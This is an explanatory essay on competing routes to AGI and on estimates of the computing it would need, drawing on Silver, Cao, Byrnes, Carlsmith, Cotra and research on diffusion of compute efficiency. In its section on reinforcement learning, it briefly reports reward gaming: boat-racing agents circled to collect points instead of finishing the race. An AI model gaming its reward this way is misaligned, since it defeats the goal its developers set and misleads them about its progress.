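new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + next estimate − old estimate)

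Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, and two moves later at 70%. With a step size of 0.1, and no reward until the game ends, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 61%. Over many games, the results gradually change its estimates for the opening moves. The brain's dopamine system appears to use the same method.

The best evidence for Silver's approach is still AlphaZero, which beat the leading chess program Stockfish without studying any human games. The skills it learned at chess were no use for other problems, but Silver hopes the learning method will carry over, so that a more advanced version could become superhuman at almost anything.

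For most work, somebody has to decide what to reward. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. There is no agreed score for running a hospital, and a system that learned by trial and error on real patients would harm some of them. Simulated patients would be safer, but then the AI could learn only what the simulator gets right.

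Developers of language models already use some reinforcement learning, when they train their models on problems with checkable answers. Silver wants reinforcement learning to be the source of the intelligence itself. That would probably take a great deal of computation, both to simulate the system's experience and because the system would have to discover by trial and error much of what a language model learns from text. The finished system might be cheaper to run, since it wouldn't have to store so much of what people have written, but this is speculative, and an AGI that works with people would have to learn a lot of it anyway.

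### Whether language models can have new ideas

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a dense net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has some holes. Cao argues that after training, a language model can recombine the information it has stored but can't produce a truly new idea without help.

Cao proposes supplementing language models with a symbolic system, which works with explicit concepts and rules. In the 1970s, researchers built AI entirely this way. One diagnostic tool used hundreds of if–then rules based on doctors' knowledge of bacterial infections, but it lacked any knowledge the doctors couldn't put into words. Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, combines symbolic methods with a language model, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. Cao thinks the human mind works by constantly revising a network of concepts, and that AI needs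 something similar to invent a concept such as entropy.

The company's early demonstration is weak evidence for this. An engineer asked its system to design a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, produced something similar when Transformer's writer and editor gave it the problem. Scientists had published papers on such structures for decades.

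Open problems in mathematics are a much better test, because nobody has written down the solution for a model to copy. Sceptics still had a reasonable case in mid-2026, when Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* noted that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had applied known techniques.

On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a service anyone can buy. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with a great deal of help from Claude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that, of the 100 open problems in mathematics mentioned most often in papers, 32 were resolved in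 the six months to early December, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found just by searching long enough, make up only 21% of OpenAI's results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The proofs vary in how original they are. One of OpenAI's papers made large progress toward the Riemann hypothesis shortly before Alpöge proved it, and describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He still called the solutions deeply creative, and repeated a common saying that mathematicians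 have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. By that standard, finding an unexpected use for an old trick is a large part of what human mathematicians do.

At least one proof seems to go further. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns which problems are hard for computers to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, says OpenAI's proof uses a completely new construction. If that is right, Cao's claim is false for any ordinary meaning of "new idea".

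Cao could still reply that a new construction within an established field is a smaller achievement than a new concept like entropy. Alexander Lerchner's proposed abstraction barrier concerns concepts like entropy, and the mathematics results don't rule it out. Choosing what to work on may also be harder than solving a problem someone else has stated. In CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, a mathematics professor gives the example of compressed sensing, which lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer scans. He believes current AI models would not have known to ask the right questions. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems already known to be open, so its successes are little evidence of whether it can choose what to work on.

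The mathematics results also make the neurosymbolic approach look less like an alternative to language models. For 42% of its problems, OpenAI supplied complete proofs in Lean, a symbolic language in which a computer can check every step. Language models already use many other symbolic systems, such as programming languages. A neurosymbolic AGI that works like this would need roughly the same hardware as a language model, because the symbolic part takes comparatively little computation. Alpöge's Lean proof has 17 million lines, and Singal, in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*, reports that checking it took hours.

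### A brain-like learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks language models will never reach AGI. He points out that people can start a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without help from any other intelligent beings. He expects that language models will always need people to assign tasks and keep such a project on course.

Byrnes thinks a better method exists mainly because of the human brain. Its cortex, the folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million units with broadly similar structure, which suggests that one learning method handles vision, language and planning alike. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small, so the method can't be enormously complicated. And people with essentially the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors invented farming, computers and rockets,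 which evolution could not have prepared them for one by one.

In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira describes the AI Byrnes has in mind as actor-critic reinforcement learning. The actor chooses what to do, and the critic estimates how well things are going, much as a chess program estimates its chance of winning. This has a lot in common with Silver's approach, but Byrnes looks to neuroscience for the missing details. He also hopes nobody finds them until researchers know how to make such a system safe.

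A brain-like AGI would differ most clearly from a language model in an unfamiliar job. Byrnes expects that a developer who wanted a language model to run a restaurant would collect files from many successful restaurants or build a simulated one for practice. A brain-like AGI would instead learn on the job, as a new owner does. The same program could learn to control a new robot within hours, because people can do that without anyone redesigning their brains.

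Of these accounts, Byrnes's has the most drastic implications for hardware. He guesses that a human-level system might need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of people and organisations could build AGI, and knowing who owned the large data centres would hardly help a government. Progress could also be sudden. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive at most two years after a time when the method still seems irrelevant to AGI, because the developers could quickly scale up, speed up and copy a working system.

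Critics ask why nobody has found such a valuable method already. Byrnes accepts that this would be unusual, but points out that good ideas sometimes go unnoticed for years, as wheels on suitcases did. Critics also object that several alternative network designs match the standard language-model design without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. But those designs also learn by predicting text, so they could all share the limitation Byrnes has in mind. Some critics also doubt that the brain is simple, because a short genome could rely on complicated machinery in the growing brain and on years of experience.

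It is also unclear why the discovery should come soon. Neuroscientists have dozens of incompatible theories about how the cortex works, and the simulations based on them are toy models. Byrnes takes this as evidence that an important algorithm is still unknown, but it could equally suggest that the algorithm is very hard to find.

One of Byrnes's arguments has become much weaker. He wrote that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, so existing human knowledge is a natural ceiling, and it is unclear how to improve them much beyond it. In mathematics, they are now well past that ceiling. They might still stop improving at that ceiling in fields where nothing can check their answers, but Byrnes would need a narrower argument than imitation to show this.

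### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would copy a brain without scientists first having to work out how it learns. They would cut a preserved brain into very thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes and use software to trace every neuron and connection. They would then simulate how the neurons affect one another and connect the simulation to a real or virtual body. If the copy were accurate enough, it should behave like the original.

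In 2024 an international team published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Researchers used it to build a simplified simulation that correctly predicted how some of the neurons respond to taste. In 2025 another team published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring diagram also doesn't directly show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in the 1980s, but decades later they still had no simulation that reproduced everything the worm does.

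Emulation is therefore unlikely to be the first route to AGI. Genewein and colleagues even say that a superintelligence might not be able to upload human brains.

Brain emulation would probably also need the most hardware of any of these approaches. Byrnes's system would include only the brain's learning method and could leave out the biological details that carry it out. People making an emulation don't know which of those details matter, so they have to simulate all that might. The human brain can therefore be used to support both the lowest and the highest expectations of how much hardware AGI will need.

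### Learning from little data and learning on the job

The objection about sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of experience, has held up better than the one about new ideas. Florida requires young learner drivers to practise for 50 hours, which is 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. The AI that drives Waymo's taxis has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 100,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation. The gap is enormous, even though the comparison is somewhat unfair. A teenager has already spent years learning to see and move, and Waymo's system surely didn't need every one of those miles to learn to drive.

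Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work at DeepMind, suggests that people may be better than AI only at learning what matters in the human world, such as recognising faces and handling social situations. If so, an AI would be at less of a disadvantage when studying proteins than when managing a team.

Inefficient learning matters little where data are plentiful or a computer can generate endless practice problems, as in mathematics, but it matters more in work that leaves few records. For example, psychotherapy sessions and many business negotiations are private, so there are hardly any recordings of them. If AI developers can't get much more of such data, their models will have to learn more from the data that exist.

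Learning after deployment is a separate problem. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once its developer releases it. The model can use new information in its prompt, and software can save notes for later, but neither changes the parameters. A new employee benefits from reading the previous employee's notes every morning, but may still lack the skill that comes from a year in the job. Developers can retrain their models every few months, which may be enough for work that changes slowly and is much the same everywhere.

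The mathematics results are weak evidence on this point, since each problem took the equivalent of a few hours and didn't require the model to get better at a particular job over months. How serious the problem is depends partly on the definition of AGI. A system with good notes and frequent retraining could meet Legg's definition of minimal AGI well before it met the Forecasting Research Institute's, which covers even desk jobs that take people years to learn.

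Marblestone points out that scaling could also solve learning after deployment indirectly, if a scaled-up model that can do research invents a solution. He doubts that this will happen soon, because he thinks getting beyond the current approach will be too hard for language models. Byrnes expects language models to remain useful research tools, like software libraries and search engines. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two, and the recent mathematics makes that view easier to believe.

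If language models discovered a design that needed only one gaming card, their developers could run a very large number of copies at once on the chips they already had.

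## Theory: estimates of AGI's computing needs taken from the brain

Byrnes's guess that AGI might need only one gaming card comes from a comparison with the human brain. The brain does everything AGI would have to do on about 20 watts. A computer that performed as much computation as the brain should therefore be powerful enough for AGI, provided someone could write the right program. But nobody knows how much computation the brain performs, or even exactly what that means for an organ that doesn't do arithmetic.

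In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain at any cognitive task. He did this work for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts. He compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one other bridge exists. Counting its bricks gives a number that is enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

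### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith gives most weight to adding up what the brain's cells do. Neurons send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, through connections called synapses. If the brain has 10^14 synapses, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second, the total is

10^14 × 0.1 = 10^13 to 10^14 × 1 = 10^14 spikes through synapses per second

The brain may have as many as 10^15 synapses, so Carlsmith extends the range to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. He assumes each spike takes one FLOP if it only adds a number to a running total in the receiving neuron, and up to 100 if the process is more complicated, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The range is the same for working out when each of the brain's 10^11 neurons should fire, at 100 to 1 million FLOP/s per neuron.

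Carlsmith expects the computation needed for learning to fall within this range too. The brain also has other kinds of signalling, but he thinks they are too slow, imprecise or rare to add much. He is less certain how much computation each spike requires. Scaling up one very detailed model of a single neuron would imply 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But many neurons seem to duplicate each other's work, so modelling every one could be wasteful, and Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing.

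Another method is to take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes about 10^9 calculations a second, assuming that it only detects edges and motion. That gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain, depending on whether one scales by weight, neurons or something else. But the retina does more than that, and scaling up from newer neural networks that predict its signals gives 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith also scales up from an image-recognition program, which needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second, roughly as fast as people can. He has to guess how much of the brain does comparable work and how much more computation the program would need to be as good as a person. These guesses, which he calls "very made-up", give 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

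The brain's energy use suggests a possible ceiling on the computing power needed to match it. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Matching the brain could take more than this, because the brain's operations may not resemble computer arithmetic, but several of the experts were confident that the brain is far below this limit.

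Carlsmith's last method, which he discusses only briefly, is based on how fast the brain moves information. One comparison suggests that the brain is no better at this than a single V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip that does about 10^14 FLOP/s. Another, based on the ratio of computation to communication in supercomputers, gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. The methods agree less than this suggests, since estimates based on the retina alone differ by a factor of 100 million. But existing machines are fast enough for most of the estimates. One H100 performs almost exactly 10^15 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer could do 400 times as much in 2020.

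### Could a gaming computer run an AGI?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) starts from Carlsmith's count and argues for the low end. The AGI he considers must be as good at inventing new science as the mathematician John von Neumann was. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090, the top gaming card when he wrote, could run such a system at human speed. He gives an 85% chance that a high-end gaming computer sold in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better. Both figures assume that researchers have spent about three years making the system efficient after learning how to build it.

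Byrnes thinks 10^14 is a much better estimate of the number of synapses than 10^15, and that one FLOP per spike is plenty. That gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, about what the RTX 4090 can do (8.3 × 10^13). He considers even this estimate generous, because it is the computing power needed to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly much faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, a programmer who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly for a chip, which Byrnes guesses would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of about 100.

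Computer chess gives some support to the idea that estimates taken from the brain overstate the computing AGI needs, though chess is much narrower than science. Byrnes estimates that a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play superhuman chess, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses.

Byrnes's memory estimate is more surprising. He reasons as follows:

1. GPT-3 could probably be compressed to about 100 GB without losing much.
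2. It holds perhaps 100 times as much knowledge of facts and language as any one person, so a person's share would take about 1 GB.
3. The brain areas that store this kind of knowledge make up roughly a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex stores about ten times as much.

Everything a person knows comes to under about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 GB, by this estimate, which is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes suggests that the brain needs so many synapses because they do calculations as well as store information, so one fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. The RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB per second from memory, so it could read all of this information 80 times a second.

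The estimate depends heavily on the second step, which is a guess. In June 2024 Byrnes added a correction after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 GB but kept the same probabilities. A system of that size would not fit on one gaming card, but it would fit on four RTX 5090s, which a keen hobbyist could afford.

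His other correction is for the difference between what a system knows and the room it needs to learn. A learner may have to track a huge number of possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence for one of them builds up. Byrnes thinks this matters for less than 1% of the brain's activity, so a compact store of settled beliefs could handle the rest. But his AGI is supposed to learn on the job, so an error in that estimate would be serious.

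Training would also take little computing by today's standards. Raising a child into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of that engineer's work. Byrnes cites an estimate that the corresponding ratio for AI models could be several hundred million. At human speed, 20 years of experience would still take 20 years on one card, so faster training would require more cards or a program that runs much faster than the brain.

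Other people's estimates differ widely. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on the website Metaculus was that a human-level system would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first one appeared. That is 3,000 times his figure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said he wouldn't be surprised if human researchers could eventually fit AGI on a home computer from 1995.

### Sparse connections and memory

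Graphics cards are bad at the kind of work the brain does. At any moment most neurons are silent, and each one connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours. A graphics card is fastest when it multiplies large tables of numbers with few zeros. If most of the entries are zero, most of its multiplications are wasted.

In the comments on Byrnes's essay, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, tries to estimate how many graphics cards a brain-sized network would need. Filling in the missing connections with zeros turns 10^14 synapses into at least 10^15, and the hardware would have to update all of them about 100 times a second. That would take 10^17 FLOP/s, or between 100 and 1,000 RTX 4090s. He also estimates that the network would need to read about 10^14 bytes a second. One card can read 10^12, so reading the data alone would require about 100 cards.

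Cannell doesn't accept that compressing the brain's knowledge would solve the problem, because he thinks a system can't both store information compactly and use it with little computation. A compact network has to use nearly all its parameters for every answer, whereas a larger, sparser one can use only the few that are relevant. If an AGI needs one byte of memory for each of the brain's synapses, it would need 100,000 GB. Holding that much would take more than 3,000 RTX 5090s, which a medium-sized company could afford but a hobbyist could not.

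Byrnes replies that if the brain used so many synapses to save computation, it should do more thinking per FLOP than a compact language model does. He estimates that GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process a piece of text and learn from it, and that the brain's language areas would use about ten times as many in the 0.3 seconds a thought might take. Cannell estimates that the two use roughly equal amounts, but he points out that the brain learned its language from perhaps a hundredth as much data. He thinks a large network makes this possible.

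The comparison between one thought and one step of GPT-3 is very loose, so it can't settle the dispute. Cannell's calculation, however, is mostly about the computing needed to copy the brain's circuits, while Byrnes is proposing a program that works on the same principles without copying the circuits. They mainly disagree about whether such a program exists. Given how little anyone knows about that, 75% confidence seems too high.

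Electricity is a weaker objection. Byrnes calculates that if chips needed 1,000 times as much power as the brain, the electricity to run an AGI would still cost only about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Why language models are so large

The largest language models have trillions of parameters. At 4 bits each, 2 trillion parameters take up 1,000 GB, ten times Byrnes's revised limit for a person. Byrnes can explain much of the difference by the huge number of facts these models store. He also expects that researchers who lack an important principle of intelligence will make up for it with scale. His biggest worry about his estimate is that they will reach AGI this way and still not find the principle years later.

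In Cannell's view, these models are small, since two trillion parameters is a fiftieth of the number of synapses in the brain, and they compensate by training on far more text than anyone could read. This fits the evidence on sample efficiency fairly well. But their success in mathematics shows that a system can do some of the hardest intellectual work with far fewer than 10^14 parameters.

Language models' computing needs look small when measured in FLOP/s instead of memory. GLM 5.2 uses 40 billion parameters for each token, so at five tokens a second, about human reading speed, it performs roughly 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or 1/2,500 of Carlsmith's central figure. Models that reason at length write many more tokens than a person would say aloud, which narrows the gap somewhat. Even so, the brain estimates are a poor guide to what an AGI based on language models would need, because they are probably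 too high for arithmetic and, if Byrnes is right, too low for memory.

These estimates cover only the computing power AGI would need, so forecasting a date also requires some account of how the right program will come about. Carlsmith stresses that creating a system as capable as the brain could be extremely hard even with a computer that could run it. Hardware that meets his central estimate has been affordable for years (ten V100s cost about $100,000 in 2020), but no one has used it to build an AGI.

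### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, assumed that developers would get the program by training a very large neural network. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation that training would take and when someone could afford it. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

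Cotra starts with the brain at 10^15 FLOP/s and assumes that the model will need ten times as much, because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's. That makes 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the time in which the model handles as much information as a person does in one second. Networks of that kind typically have about one parameter for every 30 of those FLOP, so the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Larger models need more training data, and Cotra estimates how much more from the record of existing ones. The formula is

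training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per data point × number of data points

Cotra calls the seconds per data point the effective horizon length. It is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. That is almost instant for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to run a business. With a horizon of 32 seconds and about as many data points as parameters, training takes 10^16 FLOP per second × 32 seconds per data point × 3 × 10^14 data points, or about 10^32 FLOP.

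Cotra was very unsure about the horizon, so she used three ranges. She added three other biological comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a probability of being roughly right. The table combines her probabilities with the medians from Epoch AI's summary of her work, all for 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
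| Short horizon | Brain-like network, up to 17 minutes per data point | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training would take more computation than evolution did. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies 10^15 FLOP/s by a billion seconds to get 10^24 FLOP, then raises the result about a thousandfold because AI models learn less efficiently than children. She also rules out amounts that companies had already tried, which pushes the median up further. For the evolution anchor, she assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time over 10^16 seconds, each with a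 tiny worm's brain doing 10,000 FLOP/s, which gives a total of 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra then projected what developers could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on a single training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. According to Epoch AI, the model gave a 10% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough.

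### How the anchors look now

Even 2040 is later than many current forecasts, mainly because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. According to the 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to improve about 1.3-fold a year, and they improved about threefold.

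Cotra had warned that this was the part she had studied least. Her main source was a study of programs that label images, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers couldn't test their improvements on it directly. But labeling images was an old and fairly easy task, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks.

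Multiplying effective compute by 10^12, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and Cotra's more plausible anchors, takes about 22 years if it grows 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 if it grows 10.7-fold. The retrospective also describes a test of Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which added AI's help with AI research. Correcting the growth rates moved that version's median from 2043 to 2030.

Critics had attacked other parts of the model. Yudkowsky argued that the biological comparisons were meaningless and that some new method would make them irrelevant. So far no such method has appeared, though he was right to expect AGI sooner than 2050. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model, though elaborate, depended on one or two uncertain numbers. He was mainly referring to the assumption that chips would keep improving, but he also mentioned algorithmic progress, which turned out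 to matter most.

The anchors themselves made less difference. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that removing all of them except a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. It also argues that METR's time horizons rule out the shortest range, since models can already do tasks lasting seconds without being AGI. This inference is doubtful because METR measures the length of tasks a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model must wait for feedback during training. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token, which gives immediate feedback, yet language models can do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this suggests that training with a short horizon can produce more capable models than Cotra expected.

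Cotra's estimate of model size also looks too high, at least for the kind of AI that now exists. She expected transformative AI to have about 100 times as many parameters as today's largest models. In 2020 she wrote that her framework implied that AI models were less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. A framework that ranks models by comparing their size with that of animal brains would hardly have predicted OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, when the largest models were still much smaller than a human brain.

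If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train, then training the best models of 2026 with 2020 algorithms would take roughly 10^29 FLOP, which is already past the median for the lifetime anchor. At the same rate, the best models would pass the short-horizon median in 2029 and the medium-horizon median in 2031. Byrnes's route to AGI doesn't depend on this trend, because a learning method as efficient as a child's brain would need only about 10^24 FLOP by Cotra's count, about ten times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. On that estimate, developers have had enough hardware for years and lack only the method.

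## Theory: who gains when AI computing becomes more efficient

If the first AGI comes from one of the largest training runs of its day, only a few companies will be able to afford to train it. Better chips and algorithms will make the same run cheaper every year, so more developers will be able to repeat it. But the same improvements will let the richest companies build more capable systems for the same money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe both effects with a simple model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

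### The access effect and the performance effect

Suppose a developer spends i dollars on computing for a training run. The money buys b operations, and the developer gets a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the price performance of hardware, or how many operations a dollar buys, and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, or how much performance the developer gets from those operations. Both improve over time, so a dollar buys more effective compute each year. Performance depends on effective compute, so the same i gives a higher p. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Useful abilities, such as writing working code, can appear fairly suddenly as performance rises.

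Let g be the factor by which the effective compute a fixed budget buys grows each year. Genewein and colleagues' figures of 1.5 for hardware and 3 for algorithms give g = 4.5. A training run that costs $10 billion today would then cost about $2.2 billion next year and $110 million in three years. This fall in cost is the access effect. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or almost fourfold a year.

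Meanwhile, a developer that still spends $10 billion gets 4.5 times as much effective compute after a year. If a tenfold increase is worth about 15 ECI points, its next model should score about 10 points higher, a gain called the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large AI company, a smaller company and an individual who all want a model with some new ability. The large company gets it first, the smaller one later and the individual last. By the time the individual has it, the large company has a better model.

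### How long a follower takes to catch up

A follower with 1/k of the leader's budget starts with 1/k of its effective compute. It reaches the leader's present level when its own effective compute has grown k-fold, so

years to catch up = ln k ÷ ln g

For a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget, this takes about 18 months when g is 4.5 (ln 10 ÷ ln 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years). If the follower also raises its spending 2.5-fold a year, g is about 10 and it takes 12 months.

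These figures are only an illustration. They assume that the follower's algorithms are as good as the leader's and that training takes no time. They are also sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts at a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, gives a much higher figure. It covers only how quickly later models matched earlier ones with less training computation, and forecasts a factor of about 20 over the next year.

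| Yearly gain from algorithms | g, with hardware at 1.5 | Months to close a 10-fold gap | Months to close a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 18 | 37 |
| 6 | 9 | 13 | 25 |
| 20 | 30 | 8 | 16 |

The factor of 20 is very uncertain, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. A commenter on the full post argued that the method overstates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. Newer models also do more reasoning when they answer, so running them takes more computation, which offsets some of the savings in training.

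When the follower reaches the leader's present level, the leader will have moved ahead. If both budgets stay the same, the follower is always 18 months behind. If only the leader's budget grows, the follower falls further behind. A leader whose spending grows 2.5-fold a year would increase its effective compute about 40-fold in the 18 months that the follower needs to reach today's frontier.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that a developer on a fixed budget follows the same path as the leader at about 55% of the speed. If both started at the same point, the developer would take ten years to get as far as the leader got in five and a half. So an existing ability can become steadily cheaper while the developer falls further behind the newest models.

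### When the leader's advantage lasts

A lead matters less once performance is close to its maximum. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company that spent a billion dollars on a better program would gain almost nothing.

Diminishing returns can have a similar effect. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, measure performance by loss, which is a language model's average error in predicting text. They use a curve that other researchers fitted to real training runs:

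loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is effective training compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the loss, or error, that would remain with unlimited computation. Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. The follower keeps spending $1,000 on each new model, while the leader spends about 3.6 times as much every year. With the growth rates that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use, the gap between their losses rises to about 0.20 after three years and then shrinks to 0.09 after ten. By then the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much as the follower, but both losses are close to 1.7. The timing of the peak is uncertain, since an older estimate of the exponent puts it at about ten years.

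A small difference in loss can still be important. Very few words in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that learns arithmetic hardly lowers its average loss but gains a useful skill. The argument also applies best to models that imitate human text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by practice or from their own output, which is how developers now get many of their best results.

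Fogelson and colleagues, including the same three researchers, later showed that the conclusion depends on how one measures ability. If both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially, the gap between them eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, but usually not on measures without one.

For example, suppose the leader's model makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps and the follower's in 1%. On a ten-step task with no chance to correct mistakes, the models succeed 99% and 90% of the time. If better algorithms cut both error rates tenfold, they succeed 99.9% and 99% of the time, and the gap shrinks from nine percentage points to about one. But the leader's model can still do tasks ten times as long. The longest task it can finish half the time grows from 693 steps to about 6,900, while the follower's grows from 69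 to about 690.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that, for measures without an upper limit and given fairly smooth growth, the gap between a faster-growing and a slower-growing developer closes only if the measure rises more slowly than log(log C), which itself rises extremely slowly. The ECI rises roughly in line with log C, so a constant tenfold difference in effective compute would maintain a gap of about 15 points, and a growing difference would widen the gap.

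The appropriate measure depends on the use. Someone who wants a correct tax return has little reason to pay for a model far better than the task requires. In share trading or a lawsuit, being slightly better than the opponent can be worth a great deal. For a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the important question may be whether a model is good enough. The leading developer's better model would then be reassuring only if it could be used for defence. AGI is also a fixed threshold under most definitions, so the access effect determines how many developers can reach it, even if the first developer has something much better by then.

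### Whether followers get the same algorithms

The analysis so far has given the follower the same g as the leader, which may be too generous because some algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed or replaced individual improvements in small language models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Most improvements individually saved less than half the computation, and the savings were similar at every size tested.

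The large exception was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It needed about an eighth as much computation as the design it replaced to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that algorithms became about 3,400 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 for large training runs, but the gain might be only about 20-fold for very small ones. The extrapolation is long, since their biggest model had 29 million parameters. If it is roughly right, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget misses some of the benefit of new algorithms, and a hobbyist who trains a model from scratch misses most of it.

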